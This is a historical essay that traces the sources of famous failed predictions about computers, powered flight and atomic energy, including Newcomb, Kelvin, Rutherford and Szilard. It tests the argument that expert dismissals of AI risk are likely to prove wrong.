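The Centre for Computing History's *Computers in the future may weigh no more than 1.5 tons* gives the full sentence, which compares future computers with ENIAC, the US Army's electronic calculator. ENIAC had 18,000 vacuum tubes and weighed 30 tons, while future computers might have 1,000 tubes and weigh 1.5 tons, a twentieth as much. This bold prediction was still too cautious. By 1965 the smallest model on the market weighed 59 pounds, according to TIME (2015), about a fiftieth of the forecast. Playing in the World Game attributes the error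 to the transistor and the integrated circuit. Bell Labs had announced the transistor in 1948, but nobody had built a computer with it when the prediction was made.

The remark is real and the usual wording is close, but the retelling distorts it by leaving out ENIAC, which makes a forecast of rapid progress look like a failure of imagination. The article also quotes a mathematician who found some of the machines "almost human" and said, "It gives you the creeps to think what they can do." Lists of bad predictions omit this quotation, though it is closer to the present argument about AI than anything about weight.

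### How the lines spread

The printed collections borrowed quotations from one another. Cerf and Navasky took their Watson quotation from *Facts and Fallacies*, so the two books count as one source for it. They relied on Ahl for the Olsen quotation and misspelled Olsen's name as "Olson".

The misspelling "Olson" is common on the web. It appears in USENIX's 2003 conference slide *Who said that?*, in Denison University's *Comments from the Past*, and in lists at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Cape Town. People could easily make this mistake independently, but other similarities are harder to explain that way. The Texas list and Sweeney's "famous forecasts", in *Favorite Quotations*, begin with the same four quotations in the same order. Both also caption the *Popular Mechanics* line "forecasting the relentless march of science", a joke that two people are unlikely to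 have invented separately.

People made small changes to the quotations as they copied them. The University of Cape Town's *I think there is a world market for maybe five computers* gives ENIAC 10,000 tubes instead of 18,000. Portland Community College's *History of Computers* quotes Olsen as doubting that anyone "in the right state of mind" will want a home computer. TechRadar's *Computers in the future will weigh no more than 1.5 tons* changes "may" to "will" and then says that a supercomputer weighing nearly 200 tons contradicts the prediction, but it contradicts only the altered version.

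A year and a job title make these quotations convincing because they look like a reference, but "Chairman of IBM, 1943" doesn't identify a speech or newspaper to check. Readers who do check will find that Watson ran IBM and Olsen ran DEC, and may well stop there. These details don't prove that a quotation is genuine. The USENIX slide also quotes Charles Duell, the US patent commissioner, as saying in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented. George Mason University's *Poor Predictions about Technology* corrects this, citing a 1989 article by Samuel Sass. In the 1899 report, Duell actually quoted President McKinley on the country's need for more invention.

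Snopes suggests that people enjoy such quotations because they bring successful people down to everyone else's level. One reader who learned from Ed Bott's post that the Watson line was doubtful replied that "if he didn't say it, he should have said it" and planned to use it soon.

### Bohr, Berra and a Danish joke

"Prediction is very difficult, especially about the future" is usually attributed to the physicist Niels Bohr or the baseball player Yogi Berra. It can be used to dismiss any forecast about AI, whether of doom or of safety. The earliest source O'Toole found is a 1948 Danish book by the politician K. K. Steincke, as reported in the exchange that contains Wilson (2011), *It is difficult to predict, especially the future*. In 1956 the statistician Bradford Hill used an English version and called it a Danish proverb. The first known attribution to Bohr is from 1971, nine years after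 his death.

Bohr may well have told the joke about the difficulty of predicting the future, because the Niels Bohr Archive reports that he used to credit it to the Danish artist Robert Storm Petersen. The archive doubts that Petersen invented it either, and thinks it may go back to the Danish parliament of the late 1930s. Crediting Bohr with inventing the joke is therefore a distortion. Barry Popik's *Never make forecasts, especially about the future* notes that there is no documented connection to Berra, so that attribution is apocryphal. Whoever said it first, the joke is not evidence about any particular forecast.

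### If the quotations were genuine

Even if Watson had said it in 1943, a market of five would have been a reasonable estimate for about ten years, as the computer engineer Gordon Bell pointed out. The United States had only about 100 computers in the early 1950s, according to TIME, though it had 22,500 by 1965. More importantly, an estimate of sales is a judgement about prices and customers, and the 701 cost at least $12,000 a month to rent. Such an estimate has very little to do with what the technology could eventually do. There were only a handful of computers in the world when Alan Turing warned in 1951 that machines might one day take control, so a person could expect few sales and still expect computers to become very powerful.

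The other quotations are just as irrelevant, since none of them denies that computers could be dangerous. Olsen's is about what households want, Gates's is about how long a design limit would last, and the one in *Popular Mechanics* is about weight. If Olsen's own account is right, he was objecting to machines that control people's lives, so it is odd to cite him against people who worry about AI.

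IBM's forecast for its 650 computer is a documented failure of this kind. The company expected to sell 50 and built nearly 2,000, according to the Computer History Museum. History of Computer Communications describes how IBM had to double the planned rent for its 701 to cover its costs, and customers paid it, to the "total amazement" of Watson Jr. Darwin's mistake in 1946 helps explain why such estimates fell short. He counted the problems that people already wanted to solve by machine, but people found many more uses for computers once they were available.

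These cases support the modest conclusion that even well-informed people underestimate how widely others will use a new machine. That is a reason to doubt that AI will remain a niche product. But neither sales figures nor Ballmer's opinion of the iPhone has any bearing on whether people could control AI. AI researchers' forecasts of what their machines would be able to do are much more relevant to that question.

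## What sceptics of flight printed before 1903

On 17 December 1903 Orville and Wilbur Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, made the first controlled, powered flights in a machine heavier than air. Several eminent people had called this impossible or very far off. Unlike most of the famous quotations about computers, most of these doubts can be checked against the originals, which also give the sceptics' reasons.

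Much of the scepticism was a response to Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution. In 1896 one of his unmanned, steam-driven models flew for 90 seconds and covered more than half a mile. Two years later the US Army paid him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a man. On 7 October 1903 his assistant Charles Manly took the controls, and the machine slid off its launching ramp into the Potomac River.

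### The editorial about ten million years

Two days later *The New York Times* ran an editorial headed "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", which a forum user called AernaLingus has transcribed in full. The anonymous writer called the launch a "ridiculous fiasco" and joked that Manly had worn a cork jacket to keep warm in the upper atmosphere.

After the jokes, the writer granted that Langley's equations were probably right, but argued that builders never make anything exactly as the mathematician calculated it, and that a flying machine leaves too little room for error. The writer added that birds had needed many generations to develop the right muscles, and that they at least kept trying, whereas a machine is passive matter. The writer reasoned that if a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to learn to fly easily, and a bird with no wings needs ten thousand, then mathematicians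 and mechanics might produce a working machine in "from one million to ten million years".

The number is part of the joke, since the writer made up the figures for birds and multiplied them by a thousand without giving a reason. The same sentence adds that engineers must meanwhile remove such "little drawbacks" as the relation between weight and strength in "organic materials". *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* (Funnell, 2025) quotes the word as "inorganic", which makes better sense for a machine. But the opinion behind the number was serious. The editorial ends by suggesting that inventors could spend their effort more profitably, and after Langley failed again on 8 December, another Times editorial urged him to stop wasting his time and money.

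The Wrights flew 69 days after the first editorial. The story's date, wording and interval are all correct. "Predicted" is a fair description of the writer's opinion, though nobody meant the ten million years as an estimate. Funnell treats it as a plain forecast, and also mistakes the 852 feet that the Wrights' longest flight covered that day for its height. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* is fairer, conceding that Langley's machine was a fiasco. The Times was right about that machine but wrong to generalise from it. In *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine writer of the time took a better view, regretting the newspapers' comments more than the accident because no scientist succeeds in every experiment.

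### Newcomb's scaling argument

Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, gave reasons for doubting flight that anyone can check with simple arithmetic. *McClure's Magazine* published his article "Is the Airship Coming?" in September 1901. His second article, "The Outlook for the Flying Machine", appeared in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, a fortnight after Langley's first failure.

Both articles contain the same central argument. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a machine, its volume, and therefore its weight, goes up eightfold, but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing must hold up twice as much weight. Newcomb concluded that the first successful machine would be the smallest possible one, "the handiwork of a watchmaker", and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

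*The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper digest of the 1903 article, includes Newcomb's best illustration. An inventor builds a machine small enough to fit in a watch-case, and it can lift one button. A machine twice the size might lift two or three buttons, but never more than four. Newcomb doubted that a machine of any size could lift a person.

Suppose the tiny machine weighs half as much as a button. The table shows what happens as the inventor enlarges it, first at a constant speed, as Newcomb assumed, and then with larger machines flying faster. All weights are in buttons.

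| Size | Machine's own weight | Load at the original speed | Higher speed | Load at the higher speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 times | 8 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 0 | 1.73 times | 27 |
| 4 | 32 | cannot fly | 2 times | 64 |

Newcomb is right if speed stays constant, and the machine can then barely lift itself at three times the size. But lift depends on the square of the speed as well as on the wing area. If a machine twice as large flies √2 (about 1.41) times as fast, each square foot of wing gives twice the lift, which exactly offsets the extra weight. Newcomb left speed out of his scaling law, although he explained in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, his 1906 essay collection, that at some speed a flat surface will "bear any required weight".

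For machines of the same shape, drag is a fixed fraction of weight, so doubling the size multiplies both by 8. The larger machine must also fly 1.41 times as fast, so it needs about 11 times the power, or about 41 per cent more per pound of aircraft. This was a real obstacle, and the Wrights had met it as boys with a toy flying "bat". In *Wright Brothers Aeroplane* they recalled their astonishment that "the larger the 'bat,' the less it flew", and put the increase in power at eight times. But the solution was a lighter engine, and engines had been getting lighter for years. By the mid-1890s Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, had built a steam engine weighing only 8 pounds per horsepower.

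Newcomb's law also applies only if the shape stays the same. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a designer could change the shape, in effect by joining many small machines together. Newcomb replied, "This is quite true", and then joked that enough humming-birds could carry an excursion party if anyone knew how to combine their forces.

Newcomb had also considered keeping a large machine's wings as thin as a small one's, but thought they would be too weak. In 1901 he wished for a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs about 1.1 tons, so the weight was nearly achievable, but no metal that thin is stiff. The Wrights got stiffness from the structure instead, by covering wooden frames with cloth, putting one wing above the other, and bracing them with struts and wires.

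Newcomb also argued that flying machines would be unsafe. A flying machine stays up only because it moves, so he thought any breakdown of its machinery would be "necessarily fatal", and a pilot who stopped would fall "a dead mass". Experimenters had already disproved this. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal glided without an engine in the 1890s and landed safely many times before a crash killed him in 1896. An aeroplane whose engine stops becomes a glider. A pilot lands by tilting the wings more steeply as the machine slows near the ground, a manoeuvre that Newcomb mentioned and dismissed.

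Newcomb thought people might fly one day. In 1901 he wrote that carrying even one man would take "some new metal or some new force". In the 1906 book he said it would take either a substance a hundred times as strong as steel and an unsuspected force to exploit it, or a way to reverse gravity. He believed that flight needed a scientific discovery and that inventors who rearranged known things would keep failing. The Wrights succeeded with wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which existed when he wrote. His prediction about the watchmaker was already out of date when he made it, because Langley's model had flown five years earlier.

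### Newcomb's famous sentence

People usually quote a sentence against Newcomb in which he wrote that known materials, machinery and forces cannot produce a practical flying machine, and that the "demonstration" of this was as complete as any demonstration of a physical fact could be. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* cites it from his 1906 book, *Side-lights on Astronomy*. Newcomb explains in the preface that the chapter containing the sentence comes mainly from *The Independent* and partly from *McClure's*. By 1906 the Wrights had been flying for more than two years, and in October 1905 Wilbur had flown 24 miles without landing.

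The passages that Today in Science History quotes from the 1903 article are milder. Newcomb compared flight to squaring the circle, which mathematicians had shown to be impossible, but added, "I do not claim that this is a necessary conclusion". He also thought it "quite likely" that natural forces letting people fly between continents faster than a bird would be found in the twentieth century. The 1906 chapter omits the disclaimer and replaces "quite likely" with "not impossible". So Newcomb's printed position hardened after the Wrights had flown, though hardly anyone yet believed that they had.

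Fred Kelly, the Wrights' authorised biographer, partly blamed Newcomb for that disbelief. In *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*, Kelly (1955) argued that few people read Newcomb's articles but editors did, and that no editor would report something he believed to be impossible. (The article must be older than its 1955 reprint, since Kelly wrote it soon after interviewing Orville, who died in 1948.) Dan Kumler, a former city editor of a Dayton newspaper, told Kelly that passengers on the electric railway beside the Wrights' field kept coming in to ask why the paper hadn't reported the flights. "We just didn't believe it," he said. This is a later recollection, but it is easier to trust because it embarrasses Kumler.

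Newcomb soon became a cautionary tale. In September 1911 Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled him as the authority who had branded the flying machine "a mechanical absurdity". The sentence about the demonstration is accurate if dated to 1906. Lists also credit him with calling flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible" in 1902. That line is apocryphal on present evidence, because Today in Science History has found it only in sources that give no origin for it, such as a 2003 book of foolish remarks.

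### What Kelvin wrote and said

Lists of bad predictions quote the celebrated nineteenth-century physicist William Thomson, Lord Kelvin, as saying, "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible". A University of St Andrews page of his sayings adds "Speaking in 1895" without identifying a speech. Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* marks the line as a misquotation with no known authentic source.

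Kelvin's doubts are well documented. In late 1896 Britain's Aeronautical Society was close to extinction, and its new secretary, Baden Baden-Powell, wrote to leading scientists asking them to join. Kelvin declined on 8 December, saying that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". Pritchard's *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow* prints the letter with a facsimile of the original.

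Kelvin went further in an interview with an American newspaper in April 1902, when he said that no balloon and no aeroplane would ever be "practically successful". The interviewer had just asked about navigating the air "in a commercial way", so Kelvin may have been thinking partly of business. He did doubt that flying machines would succeed, but the usual quotation distorts his view. Nobody has found a source for its wording, and it has him declaring flight impossible, which is a stronger claim than having no faith in it.

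On the same trip, he correctly predicted that wireless telegraphy across the oceans would soon succeed. The Spectator (1902) reported the prediction, which he made in a speech in New York on 22 April, and called it remarkable testimony from "a man who does not dream". A list of bad predictions would leave it out because it was right.

### Clarke's law and AI

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke generalised from these stories, describing two ways in which prophets go wrong. In a failure of imagination, nobody has yet discovered the vital fact. In a failure of nerve, the prophet has all the facts but can't see where they lead. Newcomb was one of Clarke's examples of a failure of nerve. Clarke credited him with allowing that a great discovery might make flight possible, but faulted him for not seeing that the means of flight already existed.

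Clarke's first law is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call something impossible. The law is partly a joke, since Clarke counted physicists as elderly once they were past thirty. People now use it and the stories about sceptics to support each other. In the forum thread *What was the context of Lord Kelvin's infamous statement about flying machines?*, someone asked for the source of the Kelvin line, and a member who didn't know it offered a loose version of Clarke's law instead.

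In his "fire alarm" essay on AI risk, Yudkowsky wrote that esteemed intellectuals were still calling heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights' first flight. Newcomb's book documents an interval of about two and a half years, so the claim is substantially right. His point was that people outside a field can learn of a breakthrough very late, and the newspapermen of Dayton are a good example. This would matter a great deal if a company built a dangerous AI system and outsiders refused to believe it.

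The failed-denial argument is about experts rather than outsiders, and Newcomb's case suggests looking at what the expert has shown. Newcomb showed that one design fails if an inventor enlarges it and changes nothing else, then treated this as proof that every design fails. Someone who argues that enlarging today's AI systems alone will never make them dangerous could be making the same mistake, if developers can also change how the systems work. But the sceptic might still be right, since many designs fail however much their inventors alter them.

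In 1901 Newcomb anticipated the failed-denial argument, expecting critics to cite "the names of more than one philosopher" who had wrongly called things impossible. He answered that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is not a sound inference. One of his examples was a Congress-funded expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts had ridiculed the scientists who called that idea absurd, and the scientists were right. Newcomb was wrong about aeroplanes, but his objection to the inference is correct.

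### The experts who expected flight

Sceptics were probably in the majority. Maxim recalled that when he began his experiments, people did not generally believe that a large machine could ever lift itself. But many of the people working on flight disagreed. Maxim joined the Aeronautical Society's council the same year Kelvin refused to join the society. Langley persuaded the US Army to pay for a full-sized machine, and Newcomb teased Bell for his optimism about flight.

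Wilbur Wright was the best-informed optimist. In September 1901, the month of Newcomb's article in *McClure's*, he told a meeting of engineers in Chicago that wings and engines were already good enough. Once someone solved balance and steering, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived" (quoted in *The Wright Brothers*). Yet by his own later account, he also told Orville that year that people would not fly for fifty years. Even so, he had learned from his gliders that the unsolved problem was control, while Newcomb was still worrying about weight.

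Baden-Powell made the forecast that bears most directly on AI risk. In April 1897, as Pritchard recounts, he wrote that aerial navigation would "very probably" be prominent in the next great war, and asked what Londoners would say when a hostile aircraft carrying dynamite hovered over St Paul's. German airships bombed London in 1915. Baden-Powell was right both to believe in the technology and to warn about it, so his forecast would not appear in a collection of false alarms or of failed denials.

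The flight stories show that some authorities were wrong while others, often closer to the work, were right. That gives some support to listening to people like Hubinger, who work on the technology they are worried about, but the support is limited because experimenters made mistakes too. Manly came out of the Potomac in October 1903 "delightfully confident" in Langley's design, according to the Times editorial, and the machine crashed again two months later.

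Clarke's law is about how often scientists are wrong when they call something impossible. A few famous errors cannot establish that, because people are more likely to repeat predictions that turned out wrong. Kelly reports that just before the Wrights left for Kitty Hawk, one of their neighbours remarked, "People will fly at the same time they hit on perpetual motion." The neighbour was right about perpetual motion, but people still repeat the remark because it was wrong about flight.

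## Rutherford's "moonshine" and Szilard's chain reaction

Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where physicists first split nuclei with a machine. In the usual story, he told a scientific meeting on 11 September 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". The next morning in London, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Nazi Germany that spring, read about the speech, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a road.

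This is probably the best historical case for the failed-denial argument. Rutherford was the leading authority on the subject, and the technology he dismissed produced the atomic bomb within twelve years. But the evidence for what Rutherford said is much better than for what Szilard did next, because reporters printed Rutherford's remark within days, whereas Szilard's account of the street crossing dates from more than 25 years later.

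### What the newspapers printed

Rutherford had a reason to raise the subject. In the spring of 1932 two of his staff, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, split lithium nuclei by firing protons (hydrogen nuclei) at them. According to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, the Sunday paper *Reynolds's Illustrated News* got the story first and announced that the electrical power available to mankind "may be multiplied 160 times". Rutherford gruffly told the paper that its conclusions were "fairly correct". The *Daily Mirror* commented, "Let it be split so long as it does not explode".

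Sixteen months later Rutherford opened a discussion of atomic transmutation, the changing of one element into another, at the British Association's meeting in Leicester. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reprints The Times's report from the next day. Rutherford said that these processes might release much more energy than the proton supplied, but that on average "we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He called the method poor and inefficient, and said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". He added that the subject was still scientifically interesting.

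Other reports left out "in this way". *Atomic Transmutation* (A. F., 1933), a long account in *Nature* on 16 September signed only with initials, reduced the passage to a "timely word of warning" that hopes of power from transmutation were "the merest moonshine". Newspapers in New Zealand, where Rutherford was born, had already printed a blunter version that came by cable. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved it was "moonshine" to hope that splitting atoms would release "the mighty energy of Nature". The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) ran the same cable, so the two papers count as one source.

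The most sweeping version is in a 1939 biography of Rutherford by his colleague A. S. Eve, published two years after Rutherford's death. Eve quotes him as saying that people could not control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent and were "not likely ever to be able to do so". In the short version usually quoted today, as in Europhysics News (2011), he dismisses power from the transformation of "these atoms".

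| Account | Date | What Rutherford dismisses |
|---|---|---|
| The Times | 12 September 1933 | Getting energy "in this way", then looking for power in the transformation of atoms at all |
| Cable to New Zealand | 13 September 1933 | Releasing "the mighty energy of Nature" by splitting atoms |
| A. F. in *Nature* | 16 September 1933 | Power from atomic transmutations |
| Eve's biography | 1939 | Commercial use of atomic energy, probably for ever |

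The quotation is accurate. Three accounts from the same week contain the word "moonshine", and they differ enough that they probably weren't copied from one another. Most retellings also correctly convey that a great physicist publicly dismissed atomic power. But leaving out "in this way" hides his good reason for doing so.

### Why the proton beam lost energy

When a proton enters a lithium nucleus, the combined nucleus splits into two alpha particles, which are helium nuclei. These weigh slightly less than the lithium and proton did, and the missing mass appears as about 17 million electronvolts of energy. An electronvolt is the energy a proton gains when accelerated through one volt. A proton accelerated through 100,000 volts therefore carries only 100,000 electronvolts, and each successful hit releases roughly 170 times the proton's energy. The newspaper's figure of 160 corresponds to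 a release of 16 million electronvolts, slightly below the modern value.

That gain applies only to protons that hit a nucleus. Nuclei are tiny, and they repel protons because both are positively charged. A. F. mentions the then-recent discovery in wave mechanics that a few particles can get through this barrier even when they seem to have too little energy, which is why Cockcroft and Walton's modest voltages worked. But nearly all the protons lose their energy to electrons in the target and just heat it. At 500,000 volts, between one in ten million and one in a hundred million protons split a lithium nucleus.

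The table shows what this does to the energy balance at 500,000 volts. Energies are in millions of electronvolts.

| Protons fired per split nucleus | Energy put into the beam | Energy released | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | about 17 | 17 | all of it |
| 10 million | 5 million | 17 | 1 part in 300,000 |
| 100 million | 50 million | 17 | 1 part in 3 million |

To break even, one proton in 35 would have to hit a nucleus, and that doesn't count the electricity the machine wastes. Higher voltages produce more hits, but still far too few, and each proton then takes more energy to accelerate.

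Rutherford had worked with odds like these for years. In a 1921 lecture, he estimated that one alpha particle in about ten million strikes a hydrogen atom "dead on", according to the newspaper account *Atomic Disintegration*. *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus* (Kragh, 2012) recounts that in 1925 Rutherford's colleague Patrick Blackett photographed about 420,000 tracks of alpha particles in nitrogen. Only eight, or one in 52,500, showed a nitrogen nucleus changing into oxygen, a reaction that absorbs energy.

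Rutherford was right about the method he was describing, and no power station has ever worked that way. Europhysics News likewise notes that his remark is true of a single reaction and fails only for a chain reaction. His mistake was to dismiss every method because one had failed, much as Simon Newcomb had done with aeroplanes.

Physicists already had a different projectile, the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932 while working under Rutherford. Nuclei do not repel it because it has no electric charge. According to A. F., Rutherford predicted in the same speech that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research". But physicists made neutrons by bombarding elements such as beryllium with alpha particles, and very few of the alpha particles hit a nucleus. Neutrons could therefore yield useful power only if the reaction produced its own supply of them.

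### Whether Rutherford meant it

In a 2011 paper in *Physics in Perspective*, the historian of science John Jenkin argued that Rutherford did not believe what he said. According to Backreaction's summary, Jenkin thinks Rutherford was well aware that nuclear energy might be within reach, especially with neutrons, and that his public denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a devastating new weapon in a new war.

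In 1903 Rutherford and Frederick Soddy were already writing about "atomic energy", which they thought was locked up in every atom. In 1920 Rutherford proposed the neutron, twelve years before Chadwick found it, and said that it should enter atoms readily. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared the energy might be released before people had learned to live in peace.

But Rutherford had expressed the same doubts long before anyone discovered the neutron. *The Power of the Atom*, a newspaper item from 1923, calls him "doubtful" that people could harness the atom to do their work. It explains that uranium and thorium give off energy by themselves but the other elements have reached a stable state. His fear of a weapon may have been just as old, so the date does not refute Jenkin, but it makes honest doubt a simpler explanation.

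Rutherford's openness is harder to reconcile with a policy of concealment. He confirmed the story in *Reynolds's*, his staff published their results, and he praised the neutron in the same speech that supposedly hid its importance. A reader of Backreaction objected that most scientists are too ambitious to suppress a great discovery for such reasons. Gene Dannen, who has researched Szilard for years, writes in a comment on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data that physicists of the time fundamentally believed atomic energy to be impossible. He cites the government scientist Henry Tizard, who reportedly asked, "Do you really think that the universe was made in this way?"

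The evidence for Rutherford's fear is fairly good, but the evidence that he set out to deceive is weak. He probably thought atomic power unlikely and was glad of it. The difference matters for the failed-denial argument because, if Jenkin is right, Rutherford saw the danger and reassured the public anyway, rather than failing to see what was coming. People would then have to ask whether reassuring experts are candid as well as right.

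### The crossing at Southampton Row

The main source for Szilard's half of the story is his *Reminiscences* (1968), a transcript of tapes he made around 1960, printed four years after his death. Szilard recalled being in London "about the time of" the British Association meeting and reading in the newspapers that Rutherford had called talk of releasing atomic energy on an industrial scale moonshine. This set him "pondering" as he walked the streets. According to The New York Review of Books, he objected that even the great Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent.

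He remembered stopping at a red light at Southampton Row. As he crossed, he realised that if some element absorbed one neutron and then emitted two, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He did not know which element would do this or how to look for it.

Szilard did not say what day this was, or that he crossed the road on the day he read the paper. The exact date comes from the historian Richard Rhodes, whose *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) opens on Tuesday 12 September 1933, with drizzle due in the early afternoon, in a scene that Wellerstein quotes. A historian can look up the weather, but that does not show that Szilard was at Southampton Row that morning. Rhodes also quotes Szilard as going straight on to the possibility of atomic bombs. That sentence is missing from this part of the 1968 text, so Rhodes seems to have combined two of Szilard's statements.

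Other accounts differ on the date or the prompt. Jewish Virtual Library's *Leo Szilard* dates the idea to October. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, from a US government science office, dates it to September but names Chadwick's discovery of the neutron as the prompt. Wellerstein notes that the exact timing is disputed.

In March 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent that described chains of neutrons, so he had the idea within six months of Rutherford's speech. He probably had it within four, because by his account it came before the French physicists Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie announced artificial radioactivity in early 1934. He may have had it the day after the speech, but nobody has shown that he did.

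Szilard was also better prepared than the story suggests. In 1932 he read *The World Set Free*, a novel that H. G. Wells wrote in 1913. Wells imagined scientists discovering artificial radioactivity in 1933, industry using atomic energy, and a war in 1956 in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. Szilard said the book impressed him greatly but that he took it for fiction. Later that year he told a friend that if he ever wanted to help save mankind, he would probably go into nuclear physics.

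### What Szilard had, and what he lacked

A chain reaction solves the proton beam's problem by producing its own projectiles, so the experimenter doesn't have to supply each one. If each neutron that enters a nucleus releases two more, and both of these hit other nuclei, one becomes two, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there are about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Some neutrons escape through the surface, but a larger lump has less surface for its volume and loses a smaller share of them. The critical mass is the amount of material at which production just balances these losses. Szilard believed that his patent application was the first document to develop this concept.

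Because he had read Wells, Szilard did not want the patent to become public. The law let him keep it secret only if he gave it to the government, so he assigned it to the British Admiralty.

Szilard still needed an element that could sustain a chain reaction. He favoured beryllium because published measurements of atomic masses implied that it should fall apart when a neutron hit it. But the published mass of helium was wrong, as the physicist Hans Bethe later discovered, and beryllium is stable. Wellerstein calculates that knocking a neutron out of beryllium takes about 1.67 million electronvolts, so a chain of such reactions would lose energy and stop.

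Szilard asked Blackett to help him get a large block of beryllium. Blackett answered, "you will have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England", and suggested that the Russian government might pay for it. Szilard then planned to hire someone to test all 92 known elements. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the £2,000 Szilard needed but failed.

How much the patent contained is disputed. In Restricted Data, Wellerstein closely examines the secret version. Its main example passes neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium, and relies on heavier kinds of neutron, such as two bound together, that nobody had shown to exist. Each reaction sets off only one more, so the energy would not grow explosively. Wellerstein concludes that Szilard had not described a bomb, or really a reactor, and that people in 1934 could reasonably ignore him.

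In the comments on the post, Dannen objects that the published patent leaves out some of Szilard's best work. The application of March 1934 described chains of ordinary neutrons and mentioned uranium and thorium. Dannen says Szilard proposed three likely elements, beryllium, bromine and uranium, and that "Uranium is the right answer." He also quotes Szilard as writing that a block thicker than the critical value would allow him to "produce an explosion".

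Wellerstein replies that Szilard was right about uranium by luck. Szilard picked it because it gives off alpha particles, which does not show that it can sustain a chain reaction, and he expected neutrons to make it radioactive rather than split it. That seems correct. Still, Dannen makes a good case that Szilard came close. From 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was bombarding uranium with neutrons and splitting its nuclei, but the group thought it was making heavier elements. Szilard trusted their results and did not test uranium himself. Dannen thinks that if he had, he would have noticed the extra neutrons, because he was looking for them.

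After his last candidate, indium, failed in experiments at Rochester, New York, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That month the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process called nuclear fission.

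Szilard heard the news of fission in January 1939 from the physicist Eugene Wigner in Princeton. He saw at once that the fragments should give off neutrons, and on 26 January he sent the Admiralty a telegram to keep the patent alive. He borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium, and went to Columbia University, where Walter Zinn had the right detector. On 3 March, he and Zinn observed the neutrons in one afternoon.

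That was 1,999 days after Rutherford's speech. The first self-sustaining chain reaction followed in December 1942, and the first electricity from a reactor in 1951.

### "In hours"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the best-known academics to warn about AI risk, used the story in a 2014 reply to sceptics on the website Edge. He cited Rutherford's warning and Rhodes's date for Szilard's idea. He concluded that the time between an expert declaring something impossible and the insight that makes it possible may sometimes be measured "not in centuries", as the roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested, "but in hours".

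Russell told the story again in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in which the problem of releasing nuclear energy goes from impossible to essentially solved within a day. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on another part of the book, he draws the general lesson that people cannot protect themselves from catastrophe by "betting against human ingenuity".

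Russell is right that Rutherford made a mistake. Rutherford was correct about beams, but he publicly dismissed atomic power more broadly than his calculation justified. Even without the dramatic timing, this shows that the world's leading authority on a field can be wrong about what it will achieve within a decade.

The claim that the obstacle was overcome overnight is distorted. Szilard had a new idea within months, and perhaps within hours, but it depended on an element with a property that nobody had observed, and his best guesses about which element were mostly wrong. Chemists who were not looking for a source of energy made the discovery he needed more than five years later. Russell's 2014 reply opens with the experiment of 3 March 1939, so an attentive reader can find both dates. He also quotes Nature's "merest moonshine", slightly altered, as Rutherford's own words, though it may be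 A. F.'s summary.

The companion site for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compresses the story in the same way. Its page *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* goes straight from the street crossing to Szilard's approach to the physicist Isidor Rabi, who took the idea to Fermi. Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent. That exchange took place in early 1939, after the discovery of fission, but a reader could easily suppose that it happened soon after the crossing.

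Correcting the dates only partly weakens Russell's argument. In 2014 he said that he was not proving that AI would end the world, and that a more-than-infinitesimal possibility was enough to justify concern. A five-year gap supports that about as well as a one-day gap. The correction does weaken the suggestion that a barrier to dangerous AI could disappear within a day, because the story contains no such event.

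The length of the gap is not much of a guide to AI either. The historian Spencer Weart writes that for more than five years Szilard "and he alone" had been concentrating on the problem, and he had very little money. If today's AI systems still lack something essential, the search for it could be much shorter because thousands of well-funded researchers are looking. It could also take far longer if the missing piece doesn't exist in the form they expect, as with beryllium.

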